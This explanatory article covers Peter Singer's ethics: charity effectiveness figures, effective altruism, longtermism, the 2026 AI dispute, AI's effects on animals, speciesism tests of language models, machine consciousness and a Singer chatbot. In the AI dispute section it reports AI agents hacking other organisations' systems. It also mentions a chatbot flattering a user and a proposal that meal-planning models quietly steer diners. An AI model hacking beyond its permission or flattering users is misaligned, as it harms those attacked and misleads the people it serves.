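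Singer took his numbers from GiveWell, which two people from the finance industry founded in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell publishes both figures, but they cover only donations to its current Top Charities. Its donors have given more than $2.6 billion in total, and the count of 340,000 lives leaves out any saved with the other $1.2 billion. GiveWell says the money came from more than 150,000 donors, many of whom may never have thought of themselves as effective altruists.

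GiveWell (2019) gives higher figures on a page it updated in October 2026. It reports that it had directed over $3.5 billion by September 2026, and that the funds it directed from 2009 through 2025 averted over 430,000 deaths. The two figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would not give the cost of saving a life.

The $4,100 is an estimate, since nobody can identify the children who would have died without a bed net. It is also an average over many grants, some much more effective than others. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered only grants that it expected to do at least eight times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and the average dollar did about 16 times as much. A grant that barely qualified was therefore about half as effective as the average. If new donations go to grants like that, saving another life will cost more than $4,100. The figure also leaves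 out other benefits, such as preventing cases of malaria that would not have been fatal.

Saving a life costs far more than Singer once thought. In 1999 he wrote that the price of a $1,000 suit could save five children, or $200 each. On the giving scale, someone earning $60,000 would give about $600 a year, so at $4,100 per life they would take nearly seven years to save one. The higher cost changes little under the strong principle, because $4,100 is still worth much less than a child's life. But it weakens the comparison with muddy clothes, and many people could reasonably regard losing $4,100 as morally significant.

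### Singer and the founders of effective altruism

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, decided in 2009 to give much of his income to effective charities. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and the philosopher William MacAskill. Its members pledge to give at least 10% of their income. The organisation names Singer among the ethicists who inspired Ord. MacAskill had read "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" as an undergraduate. At the time of the launch he was living on about £4,500 a year and tried to give away £900 of it.

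The founders of effective altruism adopted Singer's idea that comfortable people have a duty to help strangers, however far away. They added a public pledge and systematic research into which charities achieve most. Singer had only touched on effectiveness, remarking in his postscript that aid should be "of whatever type is most effective".

Singer was one of Giving What We Can's 23 members at its launch, according to the group, and his membership number is 16. He has said that he dates the effective altruism movement from the group's founding, though GiveWell was already two years old by then. In October 2026 he called effective altruism a movement he "helped to launch", but in the same post he credited a group of Oxford students with founding it. The second description is more exact, because Singer supplied the moral argument, joined early and brought in many readers, while others built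 the organisations.

Singer's main book on the movement is *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015). In the Boston Review essay *The logic of effective altruism* (2015), he argued that people fall short of even the lowest acceptable ethical standard unless they devote much of what they can spare to improving the world. He wrote that the money New York's big art museums were spending on extensions could instead have restored poor people's sight. *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (Rubenstein 2016), a review of Singer's book, begins with Carol Sue Snowden, an Ohio librarian who lived frugally and left over $1 million to her library and local schools. By Singer's standard she was generous, but her money could have done more good elsewhere.

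The *Boston Review* essay opens with a former student, Matt Wage, who turned down an academic career for a Wall Street job so that he could give more away (HistPhil, *In The Boston Review*, 2015). Effective altruists call this "earning to give". Its best-known practitioner was the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a New York jury convicted of fraud in 2023. Singer had said that wanting to give more does not justify breaking the law.

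### Whether aid harms political institutions

*Boston Review* published Singer's essay with responses from several critics. One was Angus Deaton, Singer's colleague at Princeton, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year. Deaton wrote that children die because governments neglect health care and people distrust their governments, not for lack of a few thousand dollars. He argued that aid often makes the politics worse, because a ruler who can rely on foreign money needs his people's support less. His example was Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, who Deaton said had won aid by improving the health of mothers and children and used it to support an oppressive regime.

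Deaton also doubted the evidence behind the charities' claims. Randomised trials compare people who receive a treatment with people who do not, so they can show whether bed nets prevent malaria in a village but not what years of foreign aid do to a state. He told students who wanted to help Africans to go to Washington or London and oppose the arms trade and harmful trade deals.

Singer replied that Deaton himself had called the case for aid against diseases such as HIV/AIDS strong. He said effective altruists would also support political reform wherever its expected value (the good it would do multiplied by its chance of success) was higher than that of health programmes. Where nobody knows the root causes of poverty or how to change them, he argued, the best that donors can do is treat the symptoms, which saves lives and preserves sight, among other benefits.

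Kuhn, in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, objected to the promise to adopt whatever works best. He had a point, because the promise protects the principle from any possible counterexample without showing whether effective altruists are in fact overlooking politics. Glennerster, a development economist and an early member of Giving What We Can, gave a more concrete answer in *The role of economics in ethics*. She pointed out that MacAskill had discussed long-shot efforts to change institutions and that the eradication of smallpox had saved at least 60 million lives.

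Singer's reply did not address Rwanda. Deaton's argument is most convincing about large payments that prop up a government, and much less so about bed nets, which a charity can hand out without giving officials money. But health charities can still relieve a government of work it ought to do. Singer had once been willing to make aid depend on politics. In his postscript, he saw a serious case for refusing aid to countries that took no steps to slow their population growth, because he feared famine would otherwise return.

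### Longtermism and extinction risk

Many effective altruists have shifted their focus from present poverty to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because it may contain so many lives. On this view, preventing human extinction can matter more than almost anything else.

In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) responded to Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that people alive now may decide whether their descendants, who might be digital minds, go on to populate the galaxy for billions of years. Singer accepted that this could be true, but he worried that people focused on such a future might treat today's problems as almost insignificant and nearly any means of reaching it as justified. He pointed out that Marx never expected a regime governing in his name to terrorise its people.

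Singer did not accuse longtermists of condoning atrocities. He advised them to choose ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now or in the near future. He suggested that reducing poverty and improving education were about as likely as anything else to send humanity in the right direction, and were worth doing anyway.

Effective altruists who discussed the column online found this implausible, since research aimed directly at a particular danger would surely do more to reduce it. Singer gave no evidence to the contrary. One commenter fairly added that his warning would apply equally to *Animal Liberation*, because someone could also cite the suffering of billions of animals to justify atrocities. Absolute limits on what people may do for a cause would give better protection against such atrocities, but a utilitarian like Singer cannot treat any limit as absolute.

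Singer has never dismissed extinction risk itself. He once told an interviewer that the case for preventing asteroid strikes was reasonably compelling because there were clear steps to take, first finding any asteroid on course for Earth and then working out how to deflect it.

### The 2026 dispute over AI

By 2026 effective altruists were more concerned about artificial intelligence than any other extinction risk, and this had brought them into conflict with the Trump administration. Many of them were warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while the administration wanted to avoid regulating AI, partly for fear of losing ground to China. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The Department of War published its "Americanism" post in mid-September, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*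 (Forlini, 2026).

In his October reply, Singer contrasted the movement's record of saving lives with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he blamed for hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He also argued that effective altruists had been right to warn a decade earlier that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had since hacked into other organisations' systems. But he wrote, "I am not an AI doomer." He believes AI can go well and is already helping in fields such as drug discovery and education.

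The hacks support the warning that AI systems may act against people's wishes. They are much weaker evidence that AI will wipe out humanity, and Singer blurs the distinction between these risks when he defines "misaligned" AI as having a propensity to want to destroy humanity. AI alignment means making systems act in line with intended goals or values, and a system can fail to do so in many less serious ways. His support for alignment work is compatible with his 2021 column, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people alive now.

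Other critics think the movement is too close to the AI industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also considers it too willing to hand the future over to AI. Jacob Davis's Jacobin article, *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), examines where the movement's money goes. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted roughly $840 million. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development.

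Davis argues that this breaks the movement's own rule of favouring neglected and solvable problems. Nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, and investors value Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-focused, at around $1.5 trillion. He adds that much safety research also makes AI more powerful, and that the grants support a small community of effective altruists.

The valuation is poor evidence about neglect because it reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn, not spending on safety. One funder's budget also does not represent the whole movement, since GiveWell expected its grants, which go mainly to global health, to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. But Davis's figures do reveal a gap in Singer's defence. The lives Singer cites were saved by low-cost health programmes, and the success of those programmes does not show that the money spent on AI safety is doing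 comparable good.

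## Artificial intelligence: its effects on animals and the possibility of conscious machines

Apart from extinction risk, Singer has written about how artificial intelligence affects animals and whether a machine could deserve moral consideration. He took up the question about machines first, in a newspaper column on rights for robots published in December 2009 with Agata Sagan, an independent researcher in Warsaw. He wrote another column, on machine ethics, in 2016. His work on AI and animals began later, with Tse Yip Fai, then his research assistant at Princeton. In *Peter Singer’s first published piece on AI*, Tse gave that label to a paper the two wrote in 2022, which may have been Singer's first academic paper on AI but came after the columns.

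### What AI does to animals

In *AI ethics*, Singer and Tse (2022) argue that people who work on the ethics of AI should take animals into account, because animals matter morally, at least to some degree, and AI systems affect them in ways that are huge in scale and often severe. Singer and Tse believe in equal consideration of interests, but their argument also works for readers who think that animals count for much less than humans.

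To find out whether the field was already doing this, they examined 71 university courses on AI or computer ethics, 68 published statements of AI principles and hundreds of papers. One course touched on wildlife preservation, but none covered AI's effects on individual animals. Only two of the statements could be said to include animals, because they mentioned "sentient beings". About a fifth of the 68 gave humans a central place or implied that only humans matter. Four papers discussed the ethics of AI's impact on animals in general terms.

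The search covered only English and Chinese, and only courses with publicly available materials, so it may have missed some teachers who raised the subject. Singer and Tse updated the figures in their 2023 slides, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*. They found the subject in none of 77 courses, seven of more than 200 papers and books, and one of 72 statements, which came from the Serbian government. The number of statements fell from two to one, presumably because they now counted only those that name animals. They also found that writers on AI mention the welfare of conscious machines, which may not exist, far more often than the welfare of animals.

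Official guidance has since changed a little. The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not mention animals. But *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) points out that a voluntary code of practice from 2025, meant to help companies comply with the Act, gives "non-human welfare" as an example of what to consider when looking for systemic risks.

Most of the animals affected by AI live on factory farms, which kill more than 70 billion mammals and birds and nearly 100 billion fish each year. AI systems on these farms can track the animals' temperature, weight, growth and sounds, and detect parasites and injuries. They can then prescribe treatment, extra feed or killing. This could help the animals, since farmers would notice illness sooner and there would be fewer workers to mistreat them.

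Singer and Tse expect the harm to outweigh these benefits. Disease limits how many animals a farmer can keep together, so better disease control allows more crowding. It also lowers costs, which makes meat cheaper. People then buy more of it, and plant-based alternatives become less competitive.

In an essay in the magazine Noema, Singer and Tse support this prediction with the history of antimicrobial drugs. Farmers began adding the drugs to feed in the mid-twentieth century, and fewer animals died. But the drugs also let farmers keep flocks and herds so large that disease would once have wiped them out. Several AI companies already advertise that their systems let farmers keep more animals in the same space. The precedent makes the prediction plausible, although Singer and Tse give no measurements from farms before and after the installation of AI. Legal limits on crowding could also prevent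 farmers from using AI this way.

They want AI companies to refuse such work and instead help develop plant-based or cell-grown meat. They also support AI systems that predict whether a chemical is toxic, because these could replace some animal tests. Laboratories in the European Union used about 850,000 animals for toxicity testing in the most recent year for which they had figures.

Singer and Tse wrote about farming again in *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (Nautilus, 2025). Farm workers occasionally report cruelty to animal welfare groups, but a fully automated farm would have no workers to do so. The article also suggests that automation could leave nobody legally responsible for the animals, because Britain's Animal Welfare Act applies to a "person" who fails to meet an animal's needs. This loophole is probably narrower than Singer and Tse fear, since the Act always treats an animal's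 owner as responsible for it.

Self-driving cars are a more hopeful case. Vehicles kill an estimated 89 to 340 million birds a year in the United States. Cars hit animals long before AI, but Singer and Tse argue that this was always an ethical problem and that AI gives manufacturers a new opportunity to solve it. A car with good sensors might react in time where a human driver often cannot. They consider it indefensible for a company not to try once it can prevent many of these deaths at little cost.

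Singer and Tse accept that self-driving cars cannot avoid harming every animal. A car that refused to drive wherever it might hit an insect would not sell, and less scrupulous manufacturers would take over the market. They therefore recommend starting with animals that a car can easily identify. But they think a car should refuse to cross a road during the mass crab migrations on Christmas Island, when a short drive might kill or injure hundreds. It is uncertain whether crabs can feel pain, but Singer and Tse think the numbers are large enough to justify caution.

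### Speciesist bias in language models

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. People wrote most of that text, so a model can absorb their speciesism. In their 2022 paper, Singer and Tse tested Delphi, a research system trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. It classed killing a dog, cat or fish as wrong, but a chicken, pig or cow as okay.

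Ghose, Tse and colleagues, including Singer, made a more systematic attempt in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024). They wrote 24 questions and requests, such as "Is it okay to eat {animal}s?", and filled in the blank with 17 different animals. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to answer each version from eight perspectives, including the model's default, utilitarianism, public opinion and the animal's own point of view. This produced 3,264 answers per model. GPT-4 then gave every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how truthfully it reflected the way people treat the animal and one for how far it considered the animal's perspective.

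Both models' answers showed less concern for commonly farmed animals, such as chickens and pigs, than for cats, dogs, dolphins and monkeys. They generally showed even less for invertebrates, and the least for shrimps. When GPT-4 answered from the standpoint of public opinion, its average score for consideration of the animal was 92 for dogs, 45 for pigs and 23 for shrimps. The wording of a request also affected the answers. Claude 2.1 replied that eating chickens was unethical, but gave chicken recipes when asked for them.

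The scores are uncertain because GPT-4 graded its own answers as well as Claude's, and because nobody knows whether a language model can represent a shrimp's point of view. Ghose and colleagues presented the system as a proof of concept and warned against using the results to rank models.

The *Nautilus* article reports some simpler tests. In 2023 Singer and Tse asked chatbots about the ethics of a farmer who poisons a neighbour's farm animals. Unless the animals were cats or dogs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually mentioned the harm to the neighbour but not to the animals. In November 2025 ChatGPT did list the suffering and death of the fish when the question was about a fish farm. When Singer and Tse asked for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues, GPT-5.1 included animal welfare or cruelty in six of ten runs, but never in the top three.

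They took this as a hopeful sign, but ten runs are very few. A model that included animals anywhere from about 30% to 80% of the time could plausibly produce six out of ten. OpenAI has also released newer models since, so the result is weak evidence of how its chatbots would answer now.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) gives less reason to expect steady improvement. Its test, SpeciesismBench, contains 1,003 statements about 44 species. A typical one praises a new pigskin jacket. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. They classed 49% of the statements about fur as wrong, and 28% of those about meat. Newer models did not consistently class more statements as wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 30%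 of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 21%.

The gap between 86% and 34% does not by itself show that the models are inconsistent, since a person can accept that a remark puts humans first and still see nothing wrong with leather. Another experiment by Jotautaitė and colleagues is stronger evidence of inconsistency. They asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models went along with about 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but objected to 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. Pigs can suffer as dogs can, so this difference is hard to defend even for someone who thinks humans matter more than any animal.

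The models were also less speciesist than people in one respect. When a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities needed the same medicine, human participants preferred to save the human, while the models showed no preference. But when choosing between boats carrying humans and boats carrying dogs or pigs, the models nearly always saved one human, even over 100 animals.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested how models act, whereas the studies above tested what they say. Ten models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, worked as travel agents with tools for searching and booking. The customers never mentioned animal welfare. One asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the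 time. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to that rate, at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 avoided exploitation only 19% of the time.

The researchers designed each request so that the harmful option matched it most closely, so a low score may result more from following the customer's request than from disregarding animals. They then changed the instructions to say that the travel company favoured trips that were good for "the people, animals, and places" they affected. Every model improved, by between 17 and 77 percentage points. Companies that want their AI agents to consider animals can therefore achieve a lot by including this in the instructions.

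### A basic level of concern, and the charge of ideology

Developers usually align AI systems with human goals or values, and most humans buy factory-farmed products. A system could therefore be well aligned by this standard and still harm animals on a large scale.

In *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025), Singer, Tse, Adrià Moret and Soenke Ziesche argue that people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice. This premise is much weaker than Singer's strong principle about poverty. They conclude that developers have strong moral reasons to give AI systems at least basic concern for animal welfare, and they recommend policies for companies and governments.

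Wesley J. Smith, who heads a centre for "human exceptionalism" at the Discovery Institute, a conservative American think tank, attacked the *Nautilus* article in *Peter Singer Decries AI "Speciesism"*, published by the institute. He argued that Singer wants AI to repeat his own "ideological obsessions" instead of describing the world accurately. He said such an AI would be a "propaganda machine" and biased against humans. His main example was Singer and Tse's complaint that a legal AI tool might class animals as property.

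Smith has a point that legal tools should accurately report where the law treats animals as property. In 2024, Ghose and colleagues similarly warned that a model trained to be kind to animals might struggle to state unpleasant truths about how people treat them. But an accurate description of the law does not settle what an AI system should recommend or do.

The 2025 proposal is also far more modest than the ideology Smith attacks. Someone who eats meat can agree that a machine should not make animals suffer when it could easily avoid it. Laws against cruelty depend on much the same idea, and they have not stopped people from eating meat.

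His objection is stronger against some of Singer's other suggestions. In the *Nautilus* article, Singer and Tse do not want a household robot to impose vegan meals on a family, partly because the family would soon get rid of the robot. But they say it would be ethically problematic if models that plan meals for families, schools or hospitals did not at least try to "tilt the balance" away from animal products. Many people eating those meals would disagree with the reasons for the tilt, and some would never know about it.

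Basic concern is not the final goal either. In a 2026 reply to two critics, Coghlan and Parker, Singer and his co-authors argued that developers should go further as this becomes feasible and desirable, as Rodriguez Moret explains in *Research*. Smith can fairly ask who will decide when it is desirable, but he cannot claim that current models are neutral, because they already protect dogs in ways they do not protect pigs.

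### Whether a machine could have interests

Singer's case for animals depends on sentience, so it could also apply to a sentient being that is not alive. In 2025 he argued that consciousness does not in principle depend on carbon, the element on which all known life is based. If an AI were conscious and could feel, it would have interests that count morally. Governments would then need expert committees and standards for how people may treat such systems.

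Singer has also considered the possibility that a machine might be conscious without feeling any pleasure or pain. By his criterion, such a machine would have no interests, so nobody could wrong it by switching it off. Under his earlier view, preference utilitarianism, someone could argue that a machine's wish to keep running counts even if the machine would feel nothing when the wish was thwarted. His present view, hedonistic utilitarianism, rules out that argument.

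In a video for Big Think, Singer imagined the other extreme, an AI that could feel joy or misery and was self-aware in the way that people are. Such an AI would be a person in his sense of the word. Asked whether it should have rights like ours, he answered, "why not", though he did not believe any such machine existed yet.

In practice, it is hard to know whether a machine feels anything. Singer and Sagan (2009) suggested looking at how its designers had programmed it. If the designers wrote the code only to make the machine appear conscious, there would be no reason to think it was. But if they gave a robot human-like capacities that might incidentally produce consciousness, there would be good reason to think it was conscious.

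Language models do not fit easily into either category. Their developers did not set out to fake consciousness, but they trained the models on text by people who often describe their feelings. A model could therefore learn to talk about pain without feeling any. The column's test gives a reason to distrust what chatbots say about themselves, but it does not show that they feel nothing. In a 2026 report, Moret, Derek Shiller and others weighed the evidence under a range of leading theories of consciousness. They found that it was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively, and models have changed a great deal since then.

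Smith had opposed Singer on this subject too, answering the 2009 column with a post whose headline said that robots will never be people and should never have rights. Singer and Sagan replied in the humanist magazine *Free Inquiry* in 2010, as Smith recounts in First Things' *Singer Versus Smith on “Robot Rights” and Human Exceptionalism*. The dispute closely resembles the one over animals. Smith gives humans a special status that no machine could earn, while Singer asks what the individual being can experience. If a machine could suffer, Singer's position would be hard to reject, because the pain would be just as bad for the machine whatever it was made of.

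Other critics reject suffering as the test of who is entitled to care. *Against AI Welfare* (2025) instead proposes a "Precarity Guideline", which would give living beings priority over AI. This is attractive in practice while nobody can tell whether machines feel anything, since animals certainly need help now. Singer could accept it as a rule for dividing attention under uncertainty, but not as a principle, because it would put a living being ahead of a machine even if both were suffering equally.

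### The Peter Singer chatbot

Singer has also let an AI speak for him. At a conference on AI and animals at Princeton in October 2023, he told Sankalpa Ghose, an AI developer, that the idea of an AI version of oneself intrigued him. After the conference, Ghose handed him a phone with a simple AI version of Singer already running. Singer asked it about the suffering of wild animals and seemed satisfied with the answer.

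Peter Singer AI opened to the public in the autumn of 2024. Ghose built it with a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the system looks for relevant passages in a library of Singer's writings and interview transcripts and passes them to a language model, which uses them to compose a reply. Ghose also wrote detailed instructions about the character it should play and the topics it should favour, and Singer commented on whether its replies were ones he would give. By December 2024 users in 100 countries had exchanged more than 70,000 messages with it. They asked it for advice and recipes, argued about philosophy and sometimes taunted it.

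*Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) contains a long conversation between the chatbot and the philosopher Matti Häyry, followed by Singer's comments. Häyry asked whether scientists should stop experimenting on *C. elegans*, a roundworm a millimetre long, in case it is sentient. The chatbot recommended weighing benefits against harms and taking precautions. Singer would have said more clearly that an animal with only a few hundred neurons probably cannot feel pain. He was also puzzled that the chatbot brought up the precautionary principle, which he thinks utilitarians should not treat as an independent principle.

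Singer found nothing seriously wrong with the chatbot's answers overall, but he agreed with Häyry that it was less likely than Singer himself to state a firm opinion or argue back. When Häyry said that he was a negative utilitarian, someone who aims only to reduce suffering, the chatbot called his perspective "thoughtful and radical". Singer would have objected that a strict negative utilitarian must refuse to make billions of people much happier if it means pricking one person's arm with a needle.

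Ghose explained that he had deliberately instructed the chatbot to be friendly because he worried that a more combative version would be easier to provoke into controversial statements that Singer would not make. That is a sensible precaution for a public website, but it leaves out much of how Singer does philosophy.
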